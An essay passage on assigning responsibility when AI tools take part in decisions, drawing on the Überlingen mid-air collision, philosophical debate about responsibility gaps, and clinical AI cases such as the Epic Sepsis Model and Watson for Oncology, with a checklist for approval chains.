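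The tree also doesn't show the consequences of an option for the person who takes it. A target for agreeing with the software, like the one reported for nH Predict, removes no branches but makes some of them risky for staff to use.

Having no alternative also does not always excuse people. Naumov and Tao base their definition on the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to argue against it. Suppose a physician gladly denies a valid claim that the system would have denied anyway. Under the test, the physician is not responsible, but many people would still blame the physician.

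Finally, a sound procedure can fail the test. Suppose two physicians judge each claim independently and a third settles disagreements. When the first two agree, neither could have guaranteed a different result, so there is a gap. The insurer should still keep a useful second opinion, and it could treat the pair as a group. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a definition under which a group is responsible if it had the power to avoid the outcome and knew it had that power. The insurer would still have to name who answers for the pair's decisions.

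### A checklist for an approval chain

Short chains are easy to check by hand, but ten yes-or-no steps can produce 1,024 paths. Jiang and Naumov show that even when everyone acts once in a fixed order, testing for gaps or diffusion belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient general solution. Designers should therefore keep the chain short and draw a separate tree for each type of case.

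1. Draw every path from the software's first output to the final decision. Include paths where somebody refuses or fails to act before a deadline.
2. Choose which outcomes to test. Testing only harmful ones will reveal fewer gaps.
3. On each path, list every party that could have guaranteed a different outcome. If the software is on the list, write down who answers for it.
4. If the list is empty, give one person on that path the power to settle the case either way. If that would remove a valuable check, name an outcome owner and record who accepted the gap.
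5. If the list has two or more names, decide whether the extra check is worth the overlap. If it is, write down what each party answers for. Otherwise remove one party's power.
6. Check that each person listed would have the information and time to know which option to choose.
7. Multiply the time needed for each case by the daily number of cases. If the total exceeds the hours available, treat that person's control as missing and test the path again.
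8. Look for forms, targets and consent rules that make one branch harder to take than another.
9. Copy the results into the RACI matrix, and repeat the test whenever the rules, the software or the staffing changes.

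## Whether clear allocation prevents unclear responsibility

An approval chain can pass every test on that checklist and still leave people arguing over who is responsible after a failure. Supporters of allocating roles in advance expect that people will know who must act and won't wait for each other. They also expect that, if something goes wrong, a court, a regulator or an injured patient will know whom to approach first. When lawyers cited non-existent cases, for example, the High Court could refer them to their regulators without working out which software had invented the citations.

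Critics doubt that naming the responsible person in a document changes what people do in a crisis, or that the person named will deserve the blame. Aviation is a well-documented test because investigators can reconstruct an accident second by second.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled the airspace from Zurich. Both aircraft had TCAS (also called ACAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The two units exchange data so that one instructs its pilots to climb and the other instructs its pilots to descend.

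Unlike modern AI, which learns from data, TCAS gives automated advice by following fixed rules. But a machine and a person gave the Tupolev's pilots contradictory instructions, which might also happen to a professional using AI. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
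| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews begin to descend |
| 21:34:59 | A Tupolev pilot points out the instruction to climb, and the commander replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
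| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

Either the controller's instruction or TCAS could have prevented the collision by itself. The BFU concluded that the instruction, although late, would have prevented it if TCAS had not reacted. *Überlingen*, an article on MiGFlug's aviation blog, quotes the investigators' finding that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

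The Tupolev crew had contradictory guidance. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". It was also unclear which pilot had that authority, because the airline's documents named the man in the left seat as commander, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right seat.

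A clear priority rule would probably have changed the outcome. The investigators assumed the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, so the crew do not seem to have distrusted it.

The rule would have changed the finding of fault much less. It would have made the Tupolev crew's mistake clearer, but it would not have excused Skyguide's staffing. Although the BFU's job was to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, it listed Skyguide's management among the causes. For years, managers had let one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. That night the controller was covering two workstations with a faulty telephone system and no visual warning of conflicts. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide received the most widespread criticism and accepted that it had not run its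 training and safety management properly. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of its employees.

Clear roles also had a drawback that night. The control room's two assistants did not ask whether the controller needed more help. Assistants told investigators that they avoided judging how controllers worked because some controllers thought this overstepped an assistant's responsibilities. An organisation that defines roles sharply should therefore also tell everyone that they may raise concerns about somebody else's work.

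### The priority rule and why it works in aviation

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. MiGFlug reports that ICAO adopted this priority in November 2003. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's version of the rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

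The controller's responsibility changes too, according to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction or leaves the assigned path to follow one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from the others affected. The controller takes the responsibility back later. Few hospital policies state as precisely when responsibility passes from one person to another, although shift changes and referrals raise the same problem.

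A fixed priority can work in collision avoidance for several reasons. The two TCAS units coordinate, so a crew that uses its own judgement can defeat the other crew's correct response. The choice is simple, and pilots have only seconds to make it. TCAS also provides the best information at that moment. FlightGlobal explains that a controller's radar is less accurate and updates more slowly, and the BFU observed that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

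Reading head scans is very different from that situation. A radiologist can look at the image, usually has minutes rather than seconds, and affects only one patient by disagreeing. If the invented hospital made its software's flags binding, it would have to treat 950 healthy patients a year as if they were bleeding. The accident shows the value of settling which instruction prevails, but it isn't a general reason to choose the machine's.

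Even in aviation, many pilots don't follow instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. Michalski and Drozdowski analysed 1,176 TCAS instructions from a year of radar data over central and western Europe in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022). In their article about the research, *What's going on up there?*, they reported that pilots followed only 38 per cent. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, says 34 per cent manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

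The 38 per cent figure makes pilots look worse than they are. Under ICAO's standard assumptions, a pilot takes five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Some pilots who did everything right would therefore fail a check at eight seconds. At 12 seconds the results were much better, but pilots still responded incorrectly to almost a third of instructions.

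Some pilots still disobey TCAS because they rely on their own sight, although they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. In EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots, respondents had not followed 15 per cent of instructions, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Guidance had encouraged this. After the collision, the UK CAA (2002) still allowed pilots to disregard TCAS if they had identified the other aircraft by sight and decided that they did not need to change course. EASA (2013), the European regulator, warned that crews might still read some manuals as giving this permission.

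Pilots also get little practice. The radar data contained 1,256 initial instructions in more than nine million flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might expect one about every nine years. An organisation with a rule for rare emergencies has to rehearse it. Aircraft passed at a safer vertical distance when pilots followed the instructions correctly, but the figures can't show whether the priority rule improved compliance, because they include no comparison from before 2003.

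### Whether anyone controls a learning system

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. If he is right, no allocation of roles can close it. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns while in use follows rules that its developer did not write and its user cannot inspect, so sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap. *Artificial intelligence in health care* applies a similar concern to a sepsis treatment system, arguing that such tools challenge the usual ways of assigning blame.

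This argument applies poorly to much medical software, because the software changes only when the developer issues an update. But fixed software can still be unpredictable in an individual case, so this point alone doesn't answer the objection.

Daniel Tigard (2021) replies that there is no such gap, because responsibility takes several forms. Someone who could not control an outcome may still have to explain it or put it right. Peter Königs (2022) argues that it is unclear when these gaps occur and why they should worry us. Maximilian Kiener (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that gaps exist, but argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI causes, even after it has happened. Kiener rejects the stronger idea that someone can volunteer in advance for blame and punishment.

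Kiener's distinction fits the outcome owner, here the hospital's medical director, who can undertake to explain every missed bleed and arrange a remedy without being to blame for each one. The director also controls more than Matthias's argument suggests. Nobody can predict which bleeds the software will miss, but the hospital knows that the software misses about 25 in 500 and can decide whether a radiologist reads the unflagged scans.

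Suppose the hospital has tested the software and given the radiologist enough time, and the radiologist reads the scan carefully, but the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. Medicine has always had cases like this, and a compensation scheme could pay the patient without finding anyone at fault. Matthias may be right that nobody is morally responsible for some harms, but an organisation can still decide who will deal with them.

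Another reply is that doctors already depend on colleagues whose reasoning they cannot inspect. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* attributes a version of this argument to Bearman and Ajjawi, and answers that clinical diagnosis is different, partly because colleagues can be questioned and held accountable. A doctor can ask a radiologist to defend a report, and the radiologist can lose a licence over it. Software cannot be penalised in this way, so it is more important to name a person who will answer for its use.

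### Naming someone who has no control

Elish warns that the person an organisation names as responsible can become a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame and the technology is protected. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet they received much of the blame.

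The nearest human at Überlingen was the air traffic controller. In 2004 a man who had lost his family in the collision killed him. The controller had some control over the situation, since the BFU thought he could have handled three aircraft safely. But he had not designed the night shift, and investigators found that nobody had told him how the technical work would affect his equipment.

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. Green argues that requiring oversight can then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that discussions of oversight usually focus on the professional's judgement and neglect whether the person affected can question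 the decision.

Naming a professional as responsible may not settle who is at fault. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

The best reply is that these are objections to bad allocation. If radiologists have to answer for scans they have no time to open, the hospital should give them the time or answer for those scans itself. Green's own remedy also allocates responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could review both.

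The organisation usually writes the allocation of responsibility, and making a radiologist responsible is cheaper than hiring another one. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that outsiders may accept holding the radiologist responsible, since participants judged radiologists without hearing much about the hospital. A regulator or professional body therefore needs to be able to reject an allocation that makes someone responsible for something they cannot control.

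### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result. The same difficulty applies to the missed bleed on the old scanner. Perhaps the radiologist would have seen it if she had had eight minutes instead of four, or if the developer had sent a clear warning, but nobody can test either possibility now.

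Thompson nevertheless argued that individuals could be responsible for their own part. Allocation makes it easier to hold them responsible, because an investigator can ask whether people did their jobs without measuring how much each of them contributed. The investigator can determine separately whether the developer sent its warning to the medical director, whether the director allowed enough time, and whether the radiologist used that time carefully.

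The Überlingen investigators made 19 safety recommendations to four bodies (ICAO and the Swiss, Russian and American aviation authorities) without calculating anybody's percentage of blame. A court that has to divide £500,000 between a hospital and a developer must use percentages, and its figures will be rough. Eliminating overlap in responsibility altogether may not be worthwhile, because theorems on approval chains show that it generally requires giving one party complete power over the result.

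### Cases that nobody foresaw

An allocation cannot cover every situation. Before the Überlingen mid-air collision, ICAO's rules barred controllers from interfering once a pilot reported a TCAS instruction, but they did not cover a controller and TCAS giving opposite instructions at the same time.

Economists' standard answer, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in 1986, is that somebody should hold the residual right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. For example, if the invented hospital's software stops flagging anything at 2 a.m. and no policy covers this, the duty manager could have the power to switch it off and call in another radiologist.

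Residual rights can also fail. ICAO's appeal to the pilot's best judgement was a residual right that let two crews decide separately when their choices had to match. If a hospital lets each department use its own judgement when the software fails, radiology may stop relying on the software while the emergency department still treats a missing flag as reassurance. When people's actions have to fit together, one person should hold the residual right for all of them.

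### Sixteen workers under three arrangements

The interviews in *From Tool to Agent* show what happens after an employer has settled who decides. The researchers spoke to 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each and found that AI was used in three roles.

| AI's role | Workers interviewed | Who decides | What the worker must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors | The doctor | The decision |
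| Arbiter | Five bankers and loan officers | The software approves or refuses the loan | Explaining the result to the customer |
| Manager | Five people, from chain crew members to a recruiting director | The software sets the expected course of action | Departing from it |

The bankers had no doubt about who decided. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen two friends in very similar situations get different results, and could only apologise. Branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters, and said the software gave them few ways to record such circumstances.

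Stating the bankers' roles more clearly would not have changed the loan decisions or whom customers blamed. A right to add information and reopen a case could have changed some decisions. The researchers also recommend explanations that staff can pass on to customers, such as what would have to change for them to get the loan. These would not change who has authority over the decision, but they would let the banker explain it properly.

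In the third arrangement, people could sometimes depart from the software's recommendation, but only those who did had to justify their decision. The recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Rewriting the formal authority would not solve this, but it might help to ask people for reasons whether they follow the recommendation or not, as in the hospital's model clause.

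The doctors made the final decision and were responsible for it, and they complained mostly about information. One radiologist wanted the software to warn when it might be less reliable at finding a bleed, for instance because of the thickness of the image slices. Such a warning could have prompted a longer look at the image from the old scanner.

These are workers' own accounts, and the researchers did not measure errors. Each arrangement also came from a different field, so some of the contrast may be due to differences between banking and medicine rather than to how authority was divided.

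### Four clinical cases

Agyei examines four cases in which responsibility for clinical AI was unclear or people did not fulfil it. A better allocation could have helped much more in some of these cases than in others.

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and doctors made the final decision. According to *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, several sites used it despite unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and its development did not include continuing feedback from clinicians. Stating the oncologist's responsibility more clearly would not have changed the outcome or fixed the product, because the oncologist already made the decision and the weakness was in the product. If a named person had been required to test the product on real cases and had the power to withdraw it, its use might have ended sooner. We can't say that this would have saved patients, because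 the best-known unsafe recommendation was for a hypothetical patient.

The Epic Sepsis Model provides a better argument for allocation. Hundreds of American hospitals used this score to warn staff about patients developing sepsis. Its developer reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* reports that an independent test found 0.63. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in hospital. About 88 per cent of alerts were false.

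No bedside doctor could have discovered this because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, while the test covered 38,455 hospital stays. Even after the results were published, neither the developer nor the hospitals had a specific duty to respond by a deadline. The developer later replaced the model with a version that performed better, though how well it did varied between hospitals.

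If each hospital had named someone to test the model before use, with authority to switch it off, staff would probably have faced fewer false alarms. The effect on deaths is unknown, because doctors may have recognised many of the cases the model missed. Naming someone would have made more difference to finding fault, because a hospital that assigned the test but didn't carry it out would have had a specific failure to explain. As it was, nobody clearly had the job.

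Agyei's third case is an algorithm that selected patients for extra care using past health spending as a measure of illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm failed to select many Black patients who needed help. Researchers found the problem by analysing the records of 49,618 patients. Giving a doctor the final say on each patient would have done little, because the doctor would not have seen the pattern across patients. Making somebody answer for the choice of measure and for comparing results between groups could have changed both the outcome and the finding of fault.

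Nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand used a Google system to check eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that the system rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because of bad lighting. The study's rules required these patients to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the image looked healthy. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

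The researchers then gave the decision to eye specialists, who reviewed the rejected images with the patients' records before anyone had to travel. This avoided some unnecessary trips without anyone being found at fault, since the nurses had followed the rules and the software had rejected images as its designers intended. The change did not improve the lighting or the internet connection, which the clinics needed money to fix.
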